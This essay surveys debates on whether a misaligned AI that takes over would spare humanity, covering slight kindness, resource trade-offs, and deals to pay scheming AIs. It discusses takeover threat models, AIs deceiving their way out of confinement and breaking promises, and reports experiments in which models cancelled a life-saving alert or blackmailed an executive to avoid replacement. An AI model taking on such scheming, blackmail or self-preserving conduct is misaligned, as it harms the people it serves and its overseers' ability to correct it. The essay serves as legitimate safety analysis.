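Some outcomes could be worse than death. An AI that cared about having living humans, but not about what they wanted, might keep them in conditions they would never have accepted and could not escape. Greenblatt also mentions that someone might threaten to harm humans. Overall, he thinks AIs are unlikely to want to kill or remake people, because on reflection they would probably want something less specific than to put the humans who happen to be alive in a particular condition. That is a reasonable guess, but it depends on how a superintelligence would revise its own goals, which nobody has observed.

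A commenter asked why an AI that acted on slight motives would act on the good ones and not the bad ones, such as a wish to optimize Earth for economic growth or beauty. Greenblatt replied that the AI could destroy Earth and still keep people alive using fairly few resources. This answers the objection for goals about the planet, since people can live somewhere else, but not for goals about the people. An AI that strongly wanted to change people and only slightly wanted to respect their wishes would change them.

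### Caring a little and doing nothing

People often fail to do things they mildly want to do, even when those things would be easy. Someone may mean for years to write to an old teacher and never do it. Greenblatt says that people and organisations almost never do a good job on priorities this small and largely unrelated to their other work, because arranging anything takes some effort and attention. An AI could likewise know that it slightly wanted to keep humans alive, but never act on it.

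Another commenter argued that long plans make this more likely. An AI with a weak preference for preserving Earth might do so if it had to decide only once. If preserving Earth took many steps, the AI could switch at any of them to something it cared about more. If it had a 90% chance of continuing at each of ten steps, it would finish only about 35% of the time.

Greenblatt considers it plausible but unlikely that AIs would let humans die through neglect. AIs running an enormous industrial expansion might be better than human organisations at looking after small priorities, and one of them could assign the job to dedicated copies of itself. The main difficulty is timing, because an AI that remembered humans only after its industry had ruined the Earth's surface might be too late to save anyone.

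### What a slight motive can prevent

An AI willing to devote a billionth of its resources to keeping people alive could prevent deaths from industrial growth, provided it was patient, had no dangerous rival and acted on that motive. Deaths in the takeover itself are harder to prevent, and so are deaths from goals that require people to be dead or altered. Greenblatt thinks an extremely small motive is unlikely to reduce these deaths much, though a large one could, for example if keeping humans alive were among the AI's top priorities. Even then, one AI's concern for people would not restrain a different AI that made an earlier, failed takeover attempt.

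Christiano thinks an AI that doesn't care about people at all might kill them just for resources, but he considers this less likely than deaths from a war between AIs, a violent takeover by weak AIs, or AIs whose preferences conflict with human survival. If he is right, a slight motive to spare people would help most against the least likely cause of death on his list. Greenblatt gives more weight to industrial growth, partly because he also counts deaths from industry built by AIs that are racing each other or impatient. Preventing those deaths would take a stronger motive or an agreement among the AIs.

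## Whether an AI would care about humans a little

An AI might spare people because someone offers it something in return, or because it cares about them a little. Christiano and Soares disagreed, in the comments on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, about whether a misaligned AI would devote even a trillionth of its effort to keeping people alive and giving them what they want.

Christiano calls this small motive kindness, though he doesn't much like the word. He means that an agent gives some weight to the preferences of whatever weaker beings exist, and he measures it by the share of its resources the agent would spend helping them. Soares thinks "kindness" suggests too much and calls it pseudokindness. A being could be pseudokind without feeling sympathy. A being that wanted to replace unhappy creatures with happier ones might be compassionate in its own way, but it wouldn't be pseudokind.

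### Christiano's case

Christiano starts from how humans treat animals. People like having cows around, and they also care a little about actual cows getting what those cows want. We kill cows for things we value, such as meat, but not for arbitrarily small gains. He thinks humanity would collectively give much more than a millionth of its resources to satisfying the preferences of weak beings.

That is a low threshold. The world produces roughly $100 trillion worth of goods and services a year, so a millionth is $100 million. Christiano points out under *But why would the AI kill us?* that a trillionth is $100 a year for the whole of humanity. He says most societies would spend far more than that on things like protecting the environment, treating fictional characters well, and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. So the only highly intelligent species we know of would spend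 at least a million times more than a trillionth of its resources on kindness. Soares and Yudkowsky seemed to him about 90% confident that AIs would spend less than a trillionth, and he wanted to know what made humans so unusual.

He also argues that messy minds have more chances to be kind. Human preferences are messy and vary both between people and within each person, and training might leave an AI with similarly messy preferences. Suppose an AI has a thousand separate drives, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being kind. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one drive is kind is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. But if the same feature of training shapes all the drives, they could all turn out unkind, however many there are. Christiano accepts that the argument is stronger when the drives are less correlated.

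Training also gives AIs reasons to behave kindly. Developers train language models to imitate text written by people, many of whom are kind, and then reward the models for answers that people like. Christiano thinks this is at least as good a reason to expect kindness as anything in human evolution. Soares and Yudkowsky doubt that an AI would pick up a preference just because its training data mention it often. On the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they guess that picking up preferences this way is a human quirk, perhaps connected with peer pressure and tribal life.

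In Yudkowsky's comparison, Bernard Arnault could easily spend $77 on a cookie if he wanted to. But if he spent $77 at a time on random things, he would run out of money after about two billion purchases, and there are many more possible things to buy than that.

Christiano claims that the AI might well want to help. A trillionth of Bernard Arnault's fortune is 17 cents, and few people would expect him to refuse to spend that to save a stranger's life. But we expect him to pay because he is human, so we need some other reason to expect an AI to help.

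### Is human kindness a fluke?

In the same thread, Christiano considered the reasons someone might think kindness is rare. The simplest is that nobody knows how to align an AI. He replied that kindness can appear without anyone aiming for it, as it did when humans evolved.

A better objection is that the argument singles out kindness only because humans happen to be kind. Any species could assume that other minds share its quirks, just as humans could notice that they like art and conclude that AIs probably would too. Christiano thinks kindness is different because any species that builds a powerful AI, kind or not, has reason to ask whether the AI will be kind to it.

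Other objections explain kindness as a by-product. People may care about strangers because an instinct for looking after babies and relatives misfires, or because a genome is too small to specify a brain precisely. Christiano replies that humans can easily tell relatives from strangers, and powerful beings from weak ones, and still care a little about all of them. Machine learning is also imprecise, and he has seen no good argument that evolution's imprecision produces kindness while machine learning's does not. He responds similarly to the idea that kindness comes from moral norms built up over generations. Those norms came to cover animals, which took no part in making them.

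The last objection Christiano lists is that kindness is one arbitrary goal among countless others, so it should make up far less than a trillionth of what a typical mind wants. He thinks our one observation, that humans are kind, should count for more than a guess about the space of possible minds. This is his best reply, but we can't learn from a single observation how much kindness varies. We would expect to see one kind species if half of all minds were kind, but we could quite possibly see one even if only one mind in a hundred were.

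Yudkowsky explains human kindness by many particulars of our history. In Christiano's summary in the thread, early humans needed to trade favours but weren't clever enough to keep an exact account of who owed what. Their neighbours were usually allies, so it was useful to be nice to whoever was around. They understood other people by imagining themselves in their place. Later they had religions and believed in objective moral truths. *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, a conversation between the blogger Scott Alexander and Yudkowsky, includes the related point that children in fairly bad surroundings can still develop empathy because humans come with the parts for it, not because every possible mind does.

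As Christiano understands it, Yudkowsky concludes that aliens might have a 5% chance of being nice and AIs about zero. Christiano finds this unconvincing because a list of ten things that made humans kinder suggests that kindness can arise in many ways. Other minds would have different influences, some of which would also make them kinder. If the influences add up, a long list makes it less likely that humans are an extreme case, because the sum of many independent influences tends to stay near its average.

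This reply assumes that the influences add up, so that a mind doesn't need all ten to be kind. If it did need all ten, and each had an independent 50% chance of being present, only about one mind in a thousand would be kind. Christiano says the ten don't look like a special combination, and nobody seems to have shown otherwise. It is also hard to say which of them have counterparts in AI training.

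Yudkowsky also uses evolution to explain why kind behaviour in training might not last. Evolution favoured people who sought out fat and sugar, and their descendants like ice cream, which their ancestors never encountered. It also favoured people who wanted sex, and their descendants invented condoms. Similarly, an AI that developers reward for kind behaviour might end up wanting something that merely resembled kindness in training. Christiano objects that Yudkowsky treats human kindness as having survived the move into the modern world, although the pressures that produced it were, if anything, weaker than those on AIs. Christiano could accept that such arguments lower the probability of a slightly kind AI to 50% or somewhat less, but not to nearly zero.

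One argument on Yudkowsky's side partly persuaded Christiano. Evolution shaped humans while they were still rather stupid. If it had optimised them for just as long after they became intelligent, they might have worked out when kindness put them at a disadvantage and stopped being kind. Developers, by contrast, keep training AI systems as the systems get smarter. Christiano concedes that an AI would eventually lose its kindness if kindness was a serious disadvantage often enough in training. He doubts that training is usually like that, since people reward a commercial model for treating them well. Training that rewards an agent for outcompeting others would be more worrying.

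Competition after training could also remove an AI's concern for humans. If AIs build further AIs for many generations, those that seize resources most effectively will multiply, and a commenter in a later discussion argued that a little concern for humans would be easy to lose in the process. Greenblatt replied that an AI that cares a little about humans can still do whatever is needed to gain long-run power and act on its concern afterwards. A motive that uses a billionth of an AI's resources gives its rivals almost no advantage. His reply is weaker for early AIs that don't plan far ahead, and for races in which saving people would take a large share of any one AI's resources.

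### What an AI might do to people it cares about

Soares's main objection is that an AI could care about people in many ways, most of which would not leave them alive and well. He agrees that people now alive might have an enjoyable future if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying the preferences of weaker beings in exactly the right way. But he thinks "satisfying preferences" is far too vague. The AI might grant people's wishes, which would ruin all but the most careful. It might do what they say they want, what their behaviour suggests they want, or what they would want if they were wiser and better informed. Soares also asks whether an AI satisfying a baby's preferences would let the baby grow up.

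Soares and Yudkowsky give more examples on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as illustrations, not predictions. An AI could grant any wish, and somebody would eventually wish for humanity's destruction. It could hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. It could count every living thing as a person and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. Or it could put everyone in a simulation without intervening further, and the first people to master the simulation would rule as dictators until the stars burned out.

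He also doubts that humans are pseudokind. He says he might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of all fish, but not if the same $5 could help them become wiser creatures that learned the meaning of friendship. If humans met a young alien civilisation, he thinks they would try to teach it about friendship rather than simply grant its wishes. People who want to protect nature might still remove the parasites that eat animals alive, and the result could be lovely by human standards but unrecognisable to the animals.

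This explains why he isn't reassured by how few resources kindness would take. The AI could use a trillionth of its resources on something close to humans that it likes better, rather than on humans as they are or on more computers.

Christiano answered that people who want to help usually ask what the other side wants. If we offered to help some creatures and learned that they considered our plan as bad as being murdered, we would try something else. He imagines a weaker species that can talk to humans and wonders, before humans arrive, whether they will kill everyone. One member hopes that humans will let the species carry on with a trillionth of the universe. Another expects humans to have such strong opinions about how the species should live that the result will be as bad as murder. Christiano thinks the first member's hope is much closer to how people would behave, because respecting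 others normally includes letting them run their own lives. An AI wouldn't have to work out anyone's ideal preferences to avoid killing them.

Another commenter suggested that anyone worried about harming weaker beings by helping them could leave them alone. Vladimir Nesov, a regular contributor to LessWrong, similarly proposed strict non-intervention as a first approximation to pseudokindness. The AI would leave humanity and its surroundings undisturbed and allow humanity some resources.

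Leaving people alone avoids most of Soares's examples, since the AI need not interpret wishes or give anyone more power than they have. But an AI rebuilding the solar system can't leave people alone by doing nothing. It has to keep industrial heat away from them, and perhaps supply light or move them, and each step raises questions about what they would accept. Leaving people alone also offers them no protection from an AI that would rather have different people.

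Soares changed his view slightly during the exchange. He wasn't sure whether he would put his confidence above 90%, and he came to think it somewhat more likely that an AI would keep existing people around and warp them in a direction it preferred. He thought Christiano's argument might support at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of that. This shift narrows the disagreement over whether AIs would be indifferent, but it offers little comfort to anyone who would count being warped as death. Christiano claimed only that an AI would probably not be indifferent, and allowed that it might be slightly cruel as well as slightly kind.

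### Whether kindness would survive reflection

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, raised a different problem in the same thread. He could imagine a roughly human-level AI with a recognisable concern for others, but he didn't expect this concern to keep its meaning as the AI became superintelligent and thought harder about its goals. Ideas such as "existing", "weak" and "preference" might turn out to be confused, as he thought ideas about gods and spirits had. Someone from an earlier age might be shocked that future people would devote nothing to the gods of the sky, but those people wouldn't think they had become cruel, because they would no longer believe that the word referred to anything.

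Habryka thinks that on reflection he would, more likely than not, give no special consideration to beings just because they were alive in 2022. An AI might similarly decide that kindness means creating some ideal version of a human. Christiano replied that this was a surprising prediction about people. He didn't believe that humans would lose 99% of their kindness to existing beings if they had enough time to think. Even if they did, a kindness of one millionth would shrink only to one hundred-millionth, which is still ten times what Greenblatt allows for keeping Earth intact. Greenblatt agreed with Christiano that most humans, and probably most aliens, would want to keep existing beings alive if those beings wanted to go on living.

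Another participant argued that a slightly kind AI would have some control over how it changed, and wouldn't go through with a process of reflection if it could see that the result would be horrifying. Habryka answered that the process needn't feel horrifying to the AI. Some people reason their way to the view that only pleasure and suffering matter, and are satisfied with the result, while he finds the same reasoning horrifying. A kind AI could therefore take care to remain kind and still end up with a form of kindness that doesn't include caring about the people it started with.

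Neither side has much evidence. Humans have never been able to rewrite their own minds, and no AI has reflected in the way Habryka describes. His argument does show that kindness in a human-level AI wouldn't be enough to establish that its superintelligent successor would be kind. But many of the same worries apply to any goal an AI has, including the goals that would lead it to take Earth apart, so the argument doesn't show that kindness would usually disappear.

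Soares says that making an AI care about humans even a tiny bit is almost as hard as the whole of alignment, if the caring has to last as the AI becomes more capable and thinks about what it wants. He thinks nearly all the work lies in defining the right goal and getting the AI to want it, so lowering the weight the AI must give that goal from 100% to a trillionth would save little work. A commenter under Greenblatt's notes similarly said that if developers could expect an AI to respect the wishes of existing beings, they would have solved 90% of the problem.

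That may be true of putting such a motive into an AI on purpose, but Greenblatt claims that a small one could easily appear by accident, without much effort beyond what companies already make for commercial reasons. The same commenter asked whether alignment would then be easy, since developers could just strengthen the existing motive. Even if weak motives of this kind are common, though, finding one in a mind nobody understands and making it outweigh everything else could be very hard.

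### From caring a little to giving up a small share

An AI that cares whether people survive would spare them only if it values their survival more than what it loses by sparing them. Let V be the total value it expects to get from everything within reach, f the share of its resources that it gives up by sparing people, and W the value it places on their survival. If its other values are linear in resources, it loses f × V by sparing people, so the condition is W > f × V, or equivalently W/V > f. For a month's delay at Ord's rate, f is about 17 trillionths.

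A reader of Greenblatt's Redwood Research notes suggested some numbers for an AI that cares slightly. The AI counts each human death as −1. A star that it uses for its own purposes is worth 1,000, and a star that humans use is worth 10. The reader took these values to favour sparing people, because 8 billion deaths would be worse for the AI than losing the solar system, and the loss from slowing down its industry would be a small fraction of the universe. On these values, the AI would keep people alive but give them no more than they needed. (The reader thought an AI with values like these very unlikely, at about 1%.)

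This AI values eight billion lives as much as 8 million stars, so it would leave the Sun and millions of other stars alone to spare people. But it would kill everyone if sparing them delayed its expansion by more than about 14 minutes. About three galaxies go out of reach every year, and if each has 100 billion stars, the AI would lose 300 billion stars for each year of delay, or 8 million in about 14 minutes.

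A month's delay would lose the AI up to 25 billion stars, so to accept it, the AI would have to value each life at about three stars, or 3,000 points. An AI that would give up one star to save a thousand lives seems, by human standards, to care quite a lot about people, even though it would give up only about four parts in 10¹⁵ of everything within reach to save all of us, which is less than a two-hundredth of a trillionth.

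The result also depends on how much the AI would lose by waiting. If alien civilisations 100 million light-years away were expanding towards us, the AI could hope for only about 4,000 galaxies. By rough estimates, it would then lose between 4 million and 12 million stars for each year it waited. Eight million stars would be worth between eight months and two years of delay, so an AI that would kill everyone if the universe were otherwise empty would spare them in this case.

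Diminishing returns change the answer much more. Suppose the AI's first star is worth 1,000 points, and every doubling of its stars after that adds another 1,000. All the stars within reach, about 2 × 10²¹ of them, are worth about 71,000 points. Losing half of them would lower the AI's total by 1,000 points, so it would give up half to save slightly more than a thousand people. It would give up all of them to save 8 billion people.

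But an AI with several goals may have both sorts of value, and then the linear one determines what it does at large scales. Suppose this AI has a second goal that values every star at one point, however many it already has. Then 8 billion lives are worth the same to it as 8 billion stars, which it would lose by delaying less than ten days. Yudkowsky similarly argues that one goal out of a hundred is enough if that goal can always use more energy.

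An AI could instead set aside a fixed share of its resources for weaker beings. If that share were a billionth, it could give up about 20 galaxies for them, however many stars each galaxy contained. Christiano suggests thinking of an AI's motives as an economy of smaller agents, a few of which are kind. If these agents agreed on how to divide their resources before they knew how large the universe was, the kind ones would keep their share. If the AI instead added everything into one total and maximised that, the kind agents would keep nothing unless helping people happened to be the best use of the resources.

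Greenblatt says that by a slight motive he means a fixed share. A commenter under his notes objected that most preferences don't work this way. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents just buys peaches, rather than spending 1% of their fruit budget on apples. Greenblatt replied that he would call that a slight preference, and that caring about people naturally means being willing to make small sacrifices for them. He thinks even fairly utilitarian people wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. The commenter accepted that humans often behave like this, but thought it a poor description of agents produced by reinforcement learning, which trains an AI by rewarding it for good results.

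The arithmetic can't settle the disagreement, which is about what sort of mind training produces, but it does show that "the AI cares slightly" can mean very different things. If it means that the AI sets aside a fixed share of its resources for people, Christiano's comparison with human spending applies directly, and a billionth is more than enough for a short delay. If it means that the AI places a fixed value on each life, and its other goals are linear in resources, then the larger the universe is, the less human lives count by comparison. Such an AI can have what looks like real concern for people and still let them die to save a few minutes.

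An AI might also have a rule against killing people instead of weighing their lives against stars. Many humans treat killing this way. A strict rule would protect people from deliberate attack however much the AI stood to gain, but a superintelligence could look for ways to get what it wanted that the rule didn't forbid. Those could still kill people as a side effect, just as humans have wiped out many species without setting out to kill them.

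### How language models weigh human lives

Mazeika, Yin, Tamirisa and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked language models which outcome they preferred in each of many pairs. They then looked for a score for each outcome that would explain a model's choices, and found that such scores fitted larger models' answers better. They also varied how many people an outcome saved to estimate how many lives from one group a model treated as equal to one life from another. OpenAI's GPT-4o treated roughly ten American lives as equal to one Japanese life, and valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

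Few people at OpenAI probably wanted these results, so the results support the idea that training gives models preferences about humans that nobody chose. But the models had to pick one of two options, and a forced choice will show a preference even when both options seem equally good. The researchers also assumed that the value of saving lives rises with the logarithm of the number saved. That builds diminishing returns into the scores, so we can't use them to work out how a model would weigh all 8 billion of us.

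*The PacifAIst Benchmark* (Herrador, 2025) tests models on 700 scenarios in which protecting people conflicts with keeping the model running, holding on to its resources or completing its goal. Of eight models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash put human safety first most often, about 90% of the time, and GPT-5 did so least often, about 79% of the time.

Models can behave differently when they act than when they answer questions. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright, Larson and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere had models run the email of an invented company. In one scenario, an executive who planned to replace the model was trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and the model could cancel the alert that would bring help. Most of the models tested were willing to cancel it. The researchers stressed how contrived the scenario was, and some models may not have believed it was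 real. In a related test, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an executive in 55% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in under 7% of those where it stated that it was being tested.

These experiments used models from 2024 and 2025, and the results are consistent with AI systems that mostly favour human safety but sometimes sacrifice it for a goal. They are much weaker evidence about a superintelligence. A model that learned from human writing will tend to give the answers people give, whether or not it has a lasting motive, and none of these models had thought through its goals and rewritten itself to pursue them better. The tests also don't come close to the choice that matters here. Almost any chatbot would choose 8 billion lives over a few distant stars if asked, but Christiano and Soares would both predict that answer, so it isn't evidence for either view.

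## Trade with humans and with aliens

An AI that cares nothing about people might still keep them alive if it got something in return. People could work for it after the takeover, or make a deal with it beforehand, while they still had some power over it. If neither worked, an alien civilisation that the AI met later might be willing to trade something for them.

### Working for the AI

Optimists often appeal to comparative advantage, the principle set out by the economist David Ricardo in 1817 that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky gives an example in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either job. If each country wants 30 of both and makes them itself, Freedonia works 26 hours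 and Sylvania works 50. If Sylvania instead makes 45 hot dogs and no buns, and Freedonia makes 15 hot dogs and 60 buns, Sylvania can trade 15 hot dogs for 30 buns. Both countries still get what they wanted, but Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania works 45.

Trade helps because making a hot dog uses time that could go into making buns. Freedonia gives up 2.25 buns for every hot dog it makes and Sylvania gives up only 1.5, so both gain at any price in between, such as 2 buns per hot dog. After a takeover, people would be in Sylvania's position. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that people may keep a comparative advantage in some jobs even after AIs surpass them at every valuable task, because AI labour may become too valuable to use on those jobs.

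But a price that benefits both sides can still be too low for one of them to live on. Yudkowsky points out that the arithmetic depends on the assumption that every worker continues to exist, which stopped being true of working horses once there were cars.

Suppose a machine uses 1 kilowatt and makes ten repairs an hour, while a person makes one. If the machine were free, no employer would pay the person more than 100 watt-hours of electricity per repair, because the machine could do it for that. A human body uses about 100 watts, and growing the food for it takes about 10 kilowatts of sunlight. Solar panels that turned a fifth of that sunlight into electricity could run two of these machines, which would make 20 repairs an hour. Even working day and night, a person would earn at most a twentieth of what the sunlight for their food was worth to the AI.

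If a machine costs c an hour to build and run and does the work of k people, wages can't stay above c/k. That limit falls as machines get cheaper and better, but people still need the same amount of food. Salib and Goldstein could be right while AI labour is scarce. But an AI can copy its software freely, and the chips and power stations that limit the number of copies use land and energy that people also need.

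People could live without wages if they owned the fields and rented them out. But an AI that had taken over could seize the fields, and comparative advantage gives it no reason to leave them with their owners. Freedonia saves one hour by trading. If it drove the Sylvanians out and settled its own workers on their land, it might gain another 50 hours of labour more productive than theirs. Yudkowsky gives the historical example of the European conquest of the Americas, where, to Europeans, Native Americans' labour was not necessarily worth more than their land.

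Grace is more hopeful that people would have something to offer. In her essay on ants, she estimates that a colony of a million eats about 2 kg of food a day, and that $5 worth of sugar would be fair compensation for a day's work. Judging by how quickly meat ants strip a carcass, she thinks such a colony could carry off about 70 grams a day, more than the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria. A human cleaner costs about $35 an hour. Ants could also trade without any skills, by leaving our houses in exchange for a plate of honey in the garden, if we could explain the offer to them.

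The ants' cleaning would be worth $5 only because we can't build something equally small that does the job for less. An AI could probably build workers better than us, and Soares's point about cows also applies, since the AI could use the same atoms to make a better trading partner. Yudkowsky similarly argues that it would be odd if people could use Earth's sunlight to make more of what a superintelligence values than the superintelligence could. Grace's argument works best for a period when AIs are powerful but their robots are still few or clumsy.

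Shulman has suggested that people could also be valuable to an AI for science. That may be true, since we are the only intelligent species it could study, but it might learn enough from a few thousand of us, or from scans.

An offer by humans to get out of the way is valuable to the AI only if removing them by force would be harder than giving them something in return. This is most likely to be true before or during a takeover.

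### Bargains struck before the takeover

In a 2022 post, Soares considers a company that has a paperclip maximizer locked in a computer and offers to let it out in return for half the universe. He expects a superintelligence would simply deceive or manipulate its way out. Even if it couldn't, he thinks its promise would probably be worthless, because it would keep the promise only if doing so led to more paperclips, and it would already be free by the time it had to hand over its half of the deal.

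Keeping the promise could be worthwhile for the AI if people released only AIs that were going to keep it. Let s be the share of the universe that the AI promises to hand over, p the chance that people release it if it will keep the promise, and q the chance that they release it if it won't. An AI that will keep its promise can expect p(1 − s) of the universe, and one that will break it can expect q. Keeping the promise is therefore better only if p(1 − s) > q, or s < (p − q)/p. If people can't tell the two kinds of AI apart, then p = q, and the AI does better by breaking its promise no matter how little it promised.

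In Soares's example, people look over the AI's code without fully understanding it, and guess there is a 50% chance it will hand over half the universe. That comes to a quarter of the universe on average, which seems better than they can expect from the next AI, so they let it out. But they would have reasoned the same way about an AI that intended to cheat them, if it looked the same to them.

The condition seems much easier to meet if people ask only for Earth. On Greenblatt's estimate, the AI would then give up less than a billionth of its resources, so people would need to be only very slightly more likely to release an honest AI than a cheat. Soares replies that once the AI is free, it can go through the records, and even scan the brains of the people who released it, to find out whether their decision depended on what it would do later. He thinks it could become confident enough to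 refuse even a single star system, which he puts at about 10⁻²⁴ of the universe. That would take about as much evidence as 80 coin tosses all coming up heads, compared with about 30 for a billionth.

This argument is convincing if the people were clearly guessing. If they had used a test that caught some cheats, that would be in the records too, and a small promise might be worth keeping.

Such a test would be hard to devise. An honest AI would want people to see that it was honest, but a dishonest one would want to look the same, and it could hide its plans in a part of its mind that people didn't understand. People would have to predict the choices of a far more intelligent version of the AI in the distant future. They would also have to say what they wanted precisely enough for the AI to give them that and not something that merely resembled it. Soares argues that anyone who could do all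 this could probably build an aligned AI, and then wouldn't need the bargain. He allows that someone might learn to read such a mind without also learning how to build a good one, but he would bet against it.

A bargain in which the AI leaves people alone with enough to live on would be easier to specify than one in which it fills half the universe with good things. But people would still have to work out whether the AI would keep the bargain.

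### Paying AIs that cooperate

If the AI does its part of a deal first and people do theirs afterwards, people no longer have to predict what a superintelligence will do. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), by Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris, proposes deals of this kind. A schemer is an AI that pretends to cooperate while looking for chances to gain power. An early schemer is too weak to have much chance of taking over (the post sets this at about 1% or less). The AI expects its developers to replace it soon with a stronger model, whose goals may be quite different from its own.

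In the post's imagined example, set in 2028, an AI called CoCo-Q sabotages safety research but never gets a good chance to seize power. Months later its successor, CoCo-R, takes over. The company could have offered to pay CoCo-Q to show that it was misaligned, stop its sabotage and report the security holes it had found. Because an AI can't own property, the money would go to a foundation whose trustees looked after the AI's interests. Most of it would stay there until people had better tools for checking whether the AI had kept its side of the deal.

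An AI that valued resources linearly might accept too. Suppose an early AI has a 1% chance of ending up in control, a later AI has a 40% chance, and people have the remaining 59%. If the early AI's help would cut the later AI's chance to 20%, people could offer it 5% of the future and still expect a much larger share than they would without the deal. If the early AI fully trusted them, it would expect 4% of the future rather than 1%, so it would gain from the deal as long as it thought they were more than 25% likely to keep the agreement.

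*Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* gives a general condition for when an AI would rather be paid than help other AIs take over. Let C be the value it places on the payment and T the value it places on an AI takeover, counting a human victory with no payment as zero. Let p be the chance that people stay in control even if it betrays them, and d the amount by which its betrayal lowers that chance. According to *Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover*, the AI cooperates if

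C × p > (T − C) × d.

Suppose p is 50%. An AI with linear values that expected a takeover to give it the whole universe would turn down a millionth of the universe if betraying people raised the chance of a takeover by more than about one in two million. An AI with sharply diminishing returns might get 90% of everything it wanted from the same payment, and it would cooperate however much its betrayal would raise the chance of a takeover. If the AIs likely to win a takeover had very different goals from the AI being paid, T would be small, and a modest payment might satisfy even an AI with linear values. The same document therefore recommends changing the training process between generations, so that an AI can't count on its successors to share its goals.

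The AI also has to believe that people will keep their side of the deal. One commenter on LessWrong argued that it might trust later AIs to reward it more than it trusts humanity, which is bad at coordinating and keeping promises. According to the compensation proposal, an AI of about human level has more reason to trust people, who already exist and can make it an offer, than a future AI, which has promised it nothing and may have no reason to reward it. This seems right for an AI that has to choose between people and an unknown successor, but less convincing once several powerful AIs exist and can make secret agreements with each other.

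*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* lists further obstacles. An AI may suspect that the offer is a test, since its developers can give it false information and even train false beliefs into it. A company has no authority to promise an AI part of the distant future. If AI progress is fast, developers may move very quickly from AIs they can control without a deal to AIs that are too strong to want one.

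Deals are easiest with AIs whose wants take few resources to satisfy. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026), by Alex Mallen, considers an AI that mainly wants high scores in training. Developers could give it the highest score after every task on which they hadn't caught it undermining them. They could even apply the training update it wanted to a copy of it that they never used. Mallen suggests offering the AI something it values as highly as a 99% chance of getting the easily provided thing it wants most. The AI would attempt a takeover only if its chance of success were higher than 0.99 times the probability it assigned to developers keeping up their side of the deal. If it were 90% sure that they would, it would need a chance of success above about 89%.

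Developers would first have to learn the AI's preferences. When Mallen tried a version of this on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, it generally denied having preferences of its own, though in one of two trials it reluctantly chose a donation to charity. An AI might also have a more ambitious goal, and meeting its easily satisfied goals would then leave it freer to pursue that one.

### Legal rights and shifting power

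Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, want the law to protect AIs' side of such bargains. They model the relationship between people and human-level AIs as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does, though both would be better off at peace. A company has reason to shut down or retrain an AI that shares only 40% of the company's goals if it could have one that shares 80%. This gives the AI reason to resist, which gives people even more reason to shut it down. Threatening to punish the AI would do little to deter it, because it already expects to be switched off.

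Salib and Goldstein argue that a right not to be shut down wouldn't solve this by itself. People couldn't credibly promise to respect the right as AIs grew stronger, and it would help one side only by harming the other. They propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, which corporations already have. An AI could then trade a cancer cure, for example, for computing power to use for its own goals. Each deal would be small enough for a court to enforce, and both sides would come to expect more from future deals than they could gain by attacking.

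They acknowledge that nobody could enforce a contract in which people and AIs agreed not to destroy each other, because the side that was destroyed could not sue. The peace they describe depends on the value of future trade, so it would last only while people had something to sell that was worth more to an AI than what it could take from them. The arithmetic about wages and sunlight suggests that this condition could fail once AIs had enough machines.

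If several AIs shared power, they might want to keep property law because each of them owned things, and people could benefit from it too. But *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* points out that people could easily respect each other's property while taking an AI's, because the line between humans and AIs is an obvious place to limit property rights. AIs could likewise respect each other's property while taking ours.

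Payments also stop working as the balance of power shifts. Suppose an AI's cooperation would ensure that people stayed in control, and the payment would give it 90% of everything it wanted. It would still betray them once it put its chance of success above 90%. Mallen says that satisfying wants that take few resources is not a solution for AIs vastly more powerful than humanity. Stastny and colleagues limit their main proposal to early AIs, though they think some deals could work with stronger AIs that have diminishing returns to resources. A commenter under *Making deals with early schemers* thought the case for such deals was extremely strong if AIs' wants were bounded even on the scale of the universe, because paying them would take a very small share of future resources.

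These proposals are therefore mainly ways to make a takeover less likely. They would protect people afterwards only if the AI kept its promises when nobody could force it to, or still wanted something that only living people could provide.

### Selling people to aliens

Soares concedes that trade could save people after a takeover in one way. He thinks it plausible that an AI would scan human brains before destroying them, in case it later met aliens who wanted the scans. Friendly aliens might pay for them and give the people somewhere to live. He does not count this as trade between people and the AI, since the people would be the goods. Their survival would depend on the aliens' compassion, and he adds that humanity would already have lost everything else it could have had.

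Scans would be enough because buyers could run them as uploads or, with good enough technology, build new bodies for them. The AI wouldn't have to preserve Earth, supply it with light or stop people there from building a rival AI. Scans would also be easier than living people to keep until a sale. If the nearest aliens are at least 100 million light-years away, as Matolcsi estimates, and both sides expand at almost the speed of light, they would take at least 50 million years to meet. An AI would probably keep people alive for that long only if it expected aliens to pay considerably more for them than for scans.

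The aliens would need something the AI wanted, which for a paperclip maximizer means paperclips or the resources to make them. Neither side could be strong enough to simply take what the other had. Most importantly, the aliens would have to care about us. Soares expects minds that evolved to have more in common with each other than with AIs produced by machine learning, so he thinks aliens are more likely than AIs to care about some of the same things we do. But he considers it entirely possible that they would have almost nothing in common with us.

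The AI would scan people only if it expected to gain more from the sale than it gave up by scanning them. If scanning everyone meant giving up a fiftieth of a galaxy, as Greenblatt's estimate for uploads implies, an AI with a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a buyer would do it only if it expected that buyer to give it more than 20 galaxies. It could accept far less if scanning didn't delay its expansion, because it would then give up little more than the storage.

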